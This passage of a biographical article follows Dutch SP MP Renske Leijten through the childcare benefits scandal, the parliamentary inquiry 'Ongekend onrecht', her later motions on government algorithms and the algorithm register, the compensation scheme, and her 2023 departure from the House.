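Leijten's own questions of 5 March, in *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Leijten and Snel, 2019), were about mistakes in restarting the child budget, a separate payment for families on lower incomes. She asked whether the same mistakes affected childcare benefit, and Snel said they did not.

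At Leijten's farewell in 2023, the Speaker called her the very first to stand up for the parents, together with Omtzigt and Azarkan (Tweede Kamer). That was generous, since the ombudsman had reported eighteen months before the three MPs took up the parents' cause, and Leijten herself dated her contact with the parents to the summer of 2019.

On 1 July 2019, Leijten sent Snel another set of questions, asking whether he respected an MP's right to information and, if so, why he would not say who had ordered further work by the ministry's computer auditors (Leijten and Snel, 2019). Three days later she told the House that the tax authority had trampled on the law (Tweede Kamer, *Stopzetten kinderopvangtoeslag*, 2019). In the same debate, Omtzigt and the VVD's Helma Lodders tabled a motion to protect the officials who had brought documents to light.

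Snel had promised in March to look into other CAF cases. On 15 July Leijten (2019) asked why it had then taken almost four months to commission the government's auditors. In September she and her SP colleague Peter Kwint objected in *Motie van de leden Leijten en Kwint* (2019) that the tax authority was withholding families' child budget to pay off alleged childcare debts. They wrote that many more parents might have lost their benefit on improper grounds.

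Days later, she and Omtzigt jointly asked questions in *Vragen van de leden Omtzigt (CDA) en Leijten (SP)* (2019) about an official who had removed a passage from the auditors' draft report in case the ministry had to release it. Neither MPs nor journalists had been able to read that passage.

### The pressure on Snel

A Council of State ruling in a CAF 11 case in April 2019 had led the cabinet to appoint an advisory committee under former minister Piet Hein Donner. In November the committee concluded that the tax authority had shown "institutional bias" in CAF 11. Less than two weeks later, Kleinnijenhuis reported in Trouw (*Staatssecretaris Snel misleidt de Kamer in toeslagenaffaire*, 2019) that Snel had known for some time of many more victims and was withholding from the House the documents that proved it.

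Parents filled the public gallery for the debate on 4 December. Many had reported their cases to an SP hotline. Leijten told Snel that the problem was much wider than CAF and the ministry already had all the hotline's reports (Tweede Kamer).

She then tabled a motion of no confidence in him with Azarkan and the independent MP Femke Merel van Kooten-Arissen. *Motie van het lid Leijten c.s.* (2019) withdraws the House's confidence without giving reasons. Omtzigt, whose party was in the cabinet, did not sign it. GroenLinks backed it reluctantly. Snels would have preferred a vote on a parliamentary questioning first. He had tabled *Motie van het lid Snels* (2019) because nobody had yet investigated the political background.

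The motion failed. Two weeks later, on 18 December, the House met to discuss the files that parents had received from the tax authority. The Tweede Kamer's *Door ouders ontvangen dossiers inzake de kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire* records that Snel asked to speak first and resigned.

### The parents outside CAF

Donner's final report in March 2020 concluded that parents caught up in CAF 11 and similar investigations had suffered from bias and deserved compensation. It concluded that parents whom the tax authority had picked out individually had been affected by a harsh law, and should get back only the money the authority had wrongly reclaimed.

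Leijten challenged this when MPs questioned Donner's committee on 18 May. She had boycotted an earlier meeting because it was closed to the public. This one was closed too, but she said she had too many questions to stay away, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een besloten gesprek* (2020).

She argued that it made no difference to a ruined family whether a CAF team or an automated selection had found them. Many parents had never learned what they had done wrong, and the tax authority could no longer tell them. It had lost documents they sent in and put aside their objections, yet they would now have to prove that they had been entitled to the money. She also disputed that the law was to blame, saying that nothing in it forbade the tax authority to consider individual circumstances.

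Donner agreed that the consequences could be just as bad outside CAF, but in his view the tax authority had reached its decisions differently. CAF parents had lost their benefit as members of a group, while the others had lost it after a check found a breach. His committee had seen no sign of systematic failure in the other cases, and those parents had been able to object and appeal at the time. He also warned against reopening decisions from fifteen years earlier, because many records were incomplete.

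Leijten had the stronger argument on the law. The Council of State had changed its interpretation seven months earlier without any change in the law, so the law had never required the harsher reading. Her claim that the selection of individuals was also biased was harder to prove. The data protection authority's report two months later supported that claim for non-Dutch applicants, but the report covered who was checked and did not establish how fairly staff then treated them.

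### The questioning committee

On 2 June 2020 the House adopted another motion by Snels, calling for a parliamentary questioning, in which MPs hear witnesses under oath. On 2 July it set up the committee, chaired by Chris van Dam (CDA). In *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* (2020), he named the other seven members: Leijten, Van Kooten-Arissen, Jeroen van Wijngaarden (VVD), Roy van Aalst (PVV), Salima Belhaj (D66), Tom van der Lee (GroenLinks) and Attje Kuiken (Labour).

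Two of the eight, Leijten and Van Kooten-Arissen, had tried to remove Snel seven months earlier, so they were hardly neutral. But the committee also had members from the VVD, CDA and D66, whose own ministers it was examining, and it presented its findings as a whole.

Its task was limited to finding out what ministers and top officials had known and done between 2013 and November 2019. Its remit excluded junior officials, blacklists, the use of nationality in risk profiles, the later compensation of parents and the role of the House itself.

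The committee demanded documents from the ministries over the summer and held its public hearings from 16 to 26 November. The Speaker later credited Leijten with a prominent role in its work. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor van mw. Leijten* (2020) is the testimony of a different Leijten, Manon Leijten, the former top civil servant at the Ministry of Finance, whom Belhaj questioned on 20 November.

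The committee published "Ongekend onrecht" on 17 December. It found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and that parents had not stood a chance for years. It spread the blame widely:

- Ministers and their top officials had several opportunities to prevent or repair the damage and did not take them. The committee judged the Ministry of Social Affairs' handling of its responsibility to be far below standard.
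- The tax authority ran the benefit as a mass process and branded parents as deliberate fraudsters over what were often administrative mistakes.
- The administrative courts upheld a harsh practice that the law did not require, and so failed to protect individual citizens.
- Cabinet and parliament together had passed a rock-hard law with too little room for individual cases.

The committee was equally critical of how the government provided information, an issue on which Leijten and Omtzigt had pressed Snel. The House had repeatedly received answers that were late, incomplete or wrong. The Tweede Kamer report concluded that in several cases the government had decided what to release according to the legal or political outcome it wanted. Van Dam told the House that this had affected even the files sent to the courts. The committee itself had to wait for documents, and some of what it received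 was incomplete.

### The cabinet resigns

Lodewijk Asscher, who had been minister of social affairs from 2012 to 2017, stepped down as Labour leader on 14 January 2021. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned the next day. Eric Wiebes, Snel's predecessor at finance and by then minister of economic affairs, left the government, while the others stayed on as caretakers. The election went ahead on 17 March as planned, with Rutte still his party's lead candidate. Geert Wilders of the PVV objected that everyone else had faced consequences while Rutte, who had chaired the ministerial committee on fraud, stayed on.

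SP leader Lilian Marijnissen spoke for the party in the debate on 19 January. She reminded Dijkhoff that he had recently dismissed a resignation as symbolic, and blamed his party's cuts to legal aid for leaving parents defenceless. Dijkhoff replied that more legal aid would only have helped parents bring more cases, which they would have lost under the case law at the time.

Dijkhoff also raised the role of the House, which the committee had not been allowed to investigate, and apologised on behalf of the VVD's MPs. He recalled that the House itself had demanded tougher checks after the Bulgarian fraud. Azarkan rejected this explanation, saying that some of the abuses were older than the fraud and that the parents were victims of officials who had broken the law on ministers' instructions. Gert-Jan Segers of the ChristenUnie tabled a motion stating that the House shared responsibility for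 laws that had turned out to be merciless (Tweede Kamer). Leijten became an MP after the House had passed the benefits law, but she served throughout the years in which successive cabinets tightened their fraud policy.

Leijten told Plat that the scandal had exposed a political system that "looks down on people" and treats some as more important than others, a problem she saw as larger than the mistakes of one cabinet. She said the parents had faced this alone, and that often even their own families had not believed them. She wanted officials to have more freedom to depart from rules that push people into poverty. The scandal had also made her famous, which she found odd. She described herself as "only a tool", but said she would obviously use the attention now that people were listening to her.

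## Digital affairs, compensation for parents and resignation, 2021 to 2023

The March 2021 election left the SP with nine MPs to cover every ministry. Leijten took on home affairs, digital affairs, and economic affairs and climate, and continued to follow the compensation of parents affected by the childcare benefits scandal. Much of her digital work grew out of that scandal, in which the tax authority had scored applications partly by nationality. She wanted to know where else the government used such systems and who had decided to use them.

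### What may the government use algorithms for?

Dutch politicians use the word "algorithm" for any automatic calculation behind a government decision, from a speeding fine to a fraud risk score. Leijten was mainly concerned about the risk scores. In March 2022 she and colleagues asked the government to stop profiling people it had no specific reason to suspect until it had cleaned up its faulty data and carried out a human rights test. Such a test already existed, but nobody had applied it to the profiles in use.

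While the ministries were searching their own systems for discriminatory algorithms, Van Baarle, Kathmann and Leijten asked for an outside check on the results (*Motie van het lid Van Baarle c.s.*, 2022). In June 2022, Van Baarle, Leijten and colleagues asked for a bill requiring government and companies to use safeguards against discrimination when developing and introducing algorithms (*Motie van het lid Van Baarle c.s.*, 2022).

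Leijten also wanted to find out where these systems came from. Rutte had chaired a ministerial committee on fraud, and some of the data sharing it started had turned out to be unlawful. Leijten (2022) asked the government to list the laws, pilots and other data schemes that had come out of the committee. On 24 May the House adopted her motion with support from parties across the political spectrum, including Rutte's VVD (Tweede Kamer, 2022).

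Leijten had asked for the list before the summer and was still asking for it ten months later. Her request had one of her broadest majorities but produced very little information. The answer was an overview of letters that ministers had sent to parliament. According to the Tweede Kamer, even the MPs of D66, the party of the responsible state secretary, Alexandra van Huffelen, called it late and incomplete.

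Leijten addressed the subject most fully in a committee debate on 15 February 2023, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023). The government had set up a public register of algorithms and appointed a supervisor, but she thought it had skipped the basic question of what algorithms may and may not do. She proposed a *waardekader*, a framework of values in which the cabinet would explain how it weighs convenience or predictive value against privacy. The House could then debate those choices, and a supervisor could check whether agencies kept to them.

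She cited the example of Amsterdam's Top400 algorithm, which she said led to children who were not criminals being listed as potential criminals and approached as such on the street. She told the committee that she did not want data surveillance by companies like Facebook or by the state.

Leijten pressed the VVD's Rahimi, a former IT entrepreneur, to say when the government should use algorithms and when it should not. He replied that without them the government would need hundreds of thousands of civil servants, and that MPs could not judge systems they could not see, so the register had to come first. That is a reasonable case for a register, but even a complete one would not show which algorithms are acceptable. GroenLinks pointed out that central government had registered fewer than thirty of the 86 or more algorithms it was known to have. Van Huffelen could not say how many high-risk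 algorithms there were, but she agreed that officials should always consider first whether they needed an algorithm at all.

### The supervisor and the register

The cabinet had appointed the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, as supervisor. The CDA's Slootweg thought the result looked more like a centre of expertise. Leijten agreed, and added that the authority had been short of money and staff for years. She suggested that the Court of Audit, which examines the algorithms themselves, might be a more logical choice.

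Slootweg preferred to strengthen the new supervisor before discussing where it belonged. Leijten warned him that the House had made this mistake three years earlier, when it decided to give the tax authority's compensation organisation a chance because people had put so much energy into it. MPs now cited that same effort as a reason not to change course. Van Huffelen denied that the data protection authority lacked enforcement power. She pointed to its 2.75 million euro fine against the tax authority for discriminatory use of nationality, according to Computable, a Dutch IT news site.

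Leijten put the two issues to a vote after a short debate on 28 March, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2023). She opened with an algorithm that Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud. She said it gave high scores to single women on social assistance who had another nationality. She asked Van Huffelen how it felt to keep learning of such systems from the media.

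In one of her two motions, Leijten asked the government to equip the data protection authority to supervise how algorithms work, what they contain and how agencies use them. Van Huffelen advised against the motion because she was already doing this. She said the authority had received extra money and its new algorithm department would work with other supervisors.

Leijten's other motion asked the cabinet to drop its plan to exempt law enforcement from the register, since law enforcement's algorithms can have the gravest consequences for people. Van Huffelen opposed this too, because people could abuse the details of some algorithms. Leijten then rewrote the request to let the police keep an algorithm secret if publication would harm an investigation, provided they gave reasons each time and let the supervisor see how it worked.

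The justice minister, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2023), was not persuaded and argued in *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* that criminals could learn police methods from an algorithm built for a particular investigation. That was a good objection to the first version, but the second already allowed for such cases.

The House voted on 4 April. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2023), it adopted the register motion against the cabinet's advice, with support from two coalition parties, D66 and the ChristenUnie, and from the PVV and most of the left. The VVD and CDA voted against. D66, the ChristenUnie and the PVV, whose votes had been decisive, all opposed the motion on the supervisor, which failed.

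Leijten's victory had limited practical effect at first. As Yeşilgöz-Zegerius pointed out, the exemption did not exist yet, because no law required anyone to use the register. Van Huffelen relied on voluntary registration for the time being. She also opposed separate Dutch rules on discrimination by algorithms, because many algorithms come from abroad. She preferred the European Union's AI Act, which was still being negotiated. Two years later the registration was still unfinished. In the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*, Six Dijkstra, an MP for the new party NSC, asked every ministry to produce a plan for it by the summer of 2025.

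Leijten objected to digital government over accessibility as well as discrimination. She recalled in the SP's *Tribune* (2025) that the party had stopped the tax authority from abolishing its paper letters, known for their blue envelopes. Nobody enjoys receiving one, she said, but many people are not good with computers and would find a fully digital service even harder to reach.

### The referendum bill

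Leijten's home affairs portfolio included the SP's long campaign for a binding corrective referendum, which would let voters strike down a law passed by parliament. Her former colleague Ronald van Raak had drafted the bill. Leijten became one of those who spoke for the party on it in the House, and the Speaker named the referendum among her subjects when she left.

Introducing a binding referendum requires a change to the constitution. Both chambers have to pass the change twice, with an election in between, and the second time by a two-thirds majority. This is much harder than passing the home care laws, for which Leijten needed only a simple majority.

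The Senate supported the referendum proposal. In December 2023, after Leijten had left, the Speaker called this a great achievement in the Tweede Kamer's *Afscheid van het lid L.M.C. Marijnissen (SP)*. Voters still could not use the referendum in the autumn of 2025, but the SP's new leader, Jimmy Dijk, wrote in the party's magazine during an election campaign that it now really seemed to be coming.

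### The case against the compensation scheme

Leijten's longest fight in these years was over the compensation scheme. The SP credits her with helping to widen it in 2020, after the government had at first expected to compensate only about 2,000 people. In April 2021 she objected that the procedure ignored the discrimination parents had suffered. The House had demanded that the government inform the people it had discriminated against, but it had not done so.

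On 7 July 2021 Leijten opened the Tweede Kamer's debate on "Ongekend onrecht", which is recorded in *Verslag parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag*. A report published the day before had shown that officials had marked people as fraudsters to clear a backlog of files. She had warned about the label "intent or gross negligence" in a dossier of complaints, and said that no other MP had taken much interest. She asked why the benefits service was still threatening to make parents repay everything if they did not quickly send in their annual childcare statement.

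She also told the House that it could have acted in 2014. That June a mother, Kristel de Waal, had emailed the childcare spokespersons of Labour, D66, the SP and GroenLinks, and about fifty parents told their stories at the time. The SP and GroenLinks asked questions in parliament but got incomplete answers, and the minister offered to brief them in confidence. Leijten said the scandal would not have happened if the House had taken the SP's questions seriously. That is a large claim, and although the SP acted on its early warning, it pursued the matter far less persistently than Leijten did from 2019.

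Much of her speech was about missing documents. She doubted that the questioning committee had received everything it demanded. It had not received an email about keeping a critical internal memo out of the archive, or any text messages from the finance minister, Wopke Hoekstra. Leijten knew that some of these messages existed because she had exchanged messages with him about the scandal. She announced a motion to have a lawyer for parliament compare what the committee had received with what journalists had since obtained.

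She ended with a retired official from the benefits service's objections department. He had noticed that the tax authority was withholding documents from the court in the CAF 11 cases and made sure they were added to the file, which helped the parents' lawyer win. The head of the tax authority then began proceedings against him for leaking. Leijten asked whether anyone had ever sent him flowers or a letter of thanks.

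The compensation organisation had existed for three years by the follow-up debate on 23 May 2023, where Leijten again spoke first. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Opvolging van het rapport Ongekend onrecht*, she first described what was going well. The government had paid off many parents' debts, some municipalities were doing their best, and a team at the state's collection agency was adapting its procedures to people instead of the reverse. But she said all of them had told her that the compensation organisation was hindering them by deciding too late and not providing the information they needed.

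That morning RTL Nieuws had reported that the organisation had been talking to the courts about longer deadlines for its decisions. By law, parents were entitled to a decision within a year. If they did not get one, they could go to court, which could set a new deadline and a penalty for missing it. Leijten asked why there was time to stretch the law but not to carry it out.

Leijten accused Rutte of indifference to the families and to the House. Documents that the questioning committee had demanded in 2020 had just turned up, two and a half years late. They had been with the state secretary's secretary, and reached MPs with a brief note that neither explained the delay nor ruled out further finds. She asked the Speaker whether the House should call in the Rijksrecherche, which investigates crimes by public officials.

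In the debate, Caroline van der Plas of the farmers' party BBB summarised the cabinet's position, which was that the compensation had proved to be a very large operation. The cabinet expected to need until at least the end of 2025 to complete most of it, and wanted to speed it up by targeting help better and contacting parents less often. Part of the delay was due to the number of applicants. By July 2021, 42,000 people had applied, far more than the roughly 26,000 whom the tax authority was thought to have wrongly accused. An organisation that cannot meet a deadline also has some reason to want a realistic one. But the deadline was the parents' main means of forcing a decision, so discussing it with the courts without telling them was bound to look like a repeat of their earlier treatment.

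The compensation scheme continued past the cabinet's target date. The cabinet Rob Jetten presented on 23 February 2026 still included a junior minister for benefits redress, according to Leiden University's *New Dutch government*. The post went to Sandra Palmen, who had also held it in the previous cabinet. As a lawyer at the benefits service in 2017, she had written the critical memo whose handling Leijten complained about in 2021.

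### Leaving the House

Leijten later said that she had decided in February 2023 to leave, which would have been before she opened the May debate. She told the SP's party council on Saturday 1 July that she was leaving. According to DutchNews' *SP MP Renske Leijten quits “toxic and slow” political bubble*, she called the political culture in The Hague "toxic" and "slow", and said it was time to find out what was happening in society and organise people there.

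The House said goodbye to her on 4 July. The Speaker read out her letter, which she had opened with a joke at her own expense. She wrote that she had always been annoyed that MPs who leave early get a letter and a speech while those who serve their full term get less, but that she intended to enjoy it now that it was her turn.

The reasons she gave were mostly about the compensation scheme. She wrote in the Tweede Kamer's record that "a piece of me died" with every progress report on it. She thought the reports used a great deal of text to justify the lack of progress, and management language to hide that families were not getting help. She found it unbearable to keep telling parents and children that MPs were doing their best when she believed sheer unwillingness and indifference were holding everything up.

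More generally, she wrote that debates about tone distracted from substance and that answering criticism with "but we meant well" was a way of avoiding it. She thanked the House's messengers, cleaners, cooks and security staff. She also recalled Jan Troost, who had visited two months earlier for his last wish. He had threatened to haunt MPs if they forgot the rights of disabled people, and Leijten promised to join him.

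The Speaker, Vera Bergkamp, said that Leijten had spoken for the parents and had also telephoned aldermen and officials to get help for individual families, and that she was still in personal contact with many of them. Omtzigt told DutchNews that she had given her all, particularly for people nobody sees or hears. Van der Plas called her a role model, and Labour's Attje Kuiken praised her knowledge and combativeness. Nicole Temmink took over her seat on 5 July. Two days later Rutte's cabinet fell over asylum policy, which led to the early election in November.

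### Since 2023

In January 2024 Leijten told the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that nobody can function in the job once frustration takes over. She also said that being almost canonised alongside Omtzigt had scared her.

She has stayed active in the SP. In 2025 she was working on a project called *De overheid van ons* (Our Government) with a senator, a member of the party executive and two aldermen. Dijk interviewed her about it for the SP's magazine that autumn. She said that the party opposes leaving public services to the market, but that people reasonably ask whether the state that produced the benefits scandal should run them instead. The group had started surveying civil servants about how much freedom they have in their work and which rule they would most like to abolish.

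Many of the complaints she heard were about what she called double distrust, meaning that the government distrusts both people who apply for something and its own staff, who have to follow protocols and meet targets. In the benefits scandal, she said, this meant that officials handling objections could not simply decide that nothing was wrong. She blamed the habit of running government like a business.

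As a remedy, Leijten argued for a higher minimum income, so that people would need fewer benefits and the government fewer officials to check them. Childcare benefit is harder to replace this way, because even parents on good incomes may struggle to pay for childcare. She said the state had handed childcare to shareholders, prices had risen sharply, and the state had then needed a service of 3,000 people to help parents pay. She wanted childcare without a profit motive, though not necessarily run by the government.
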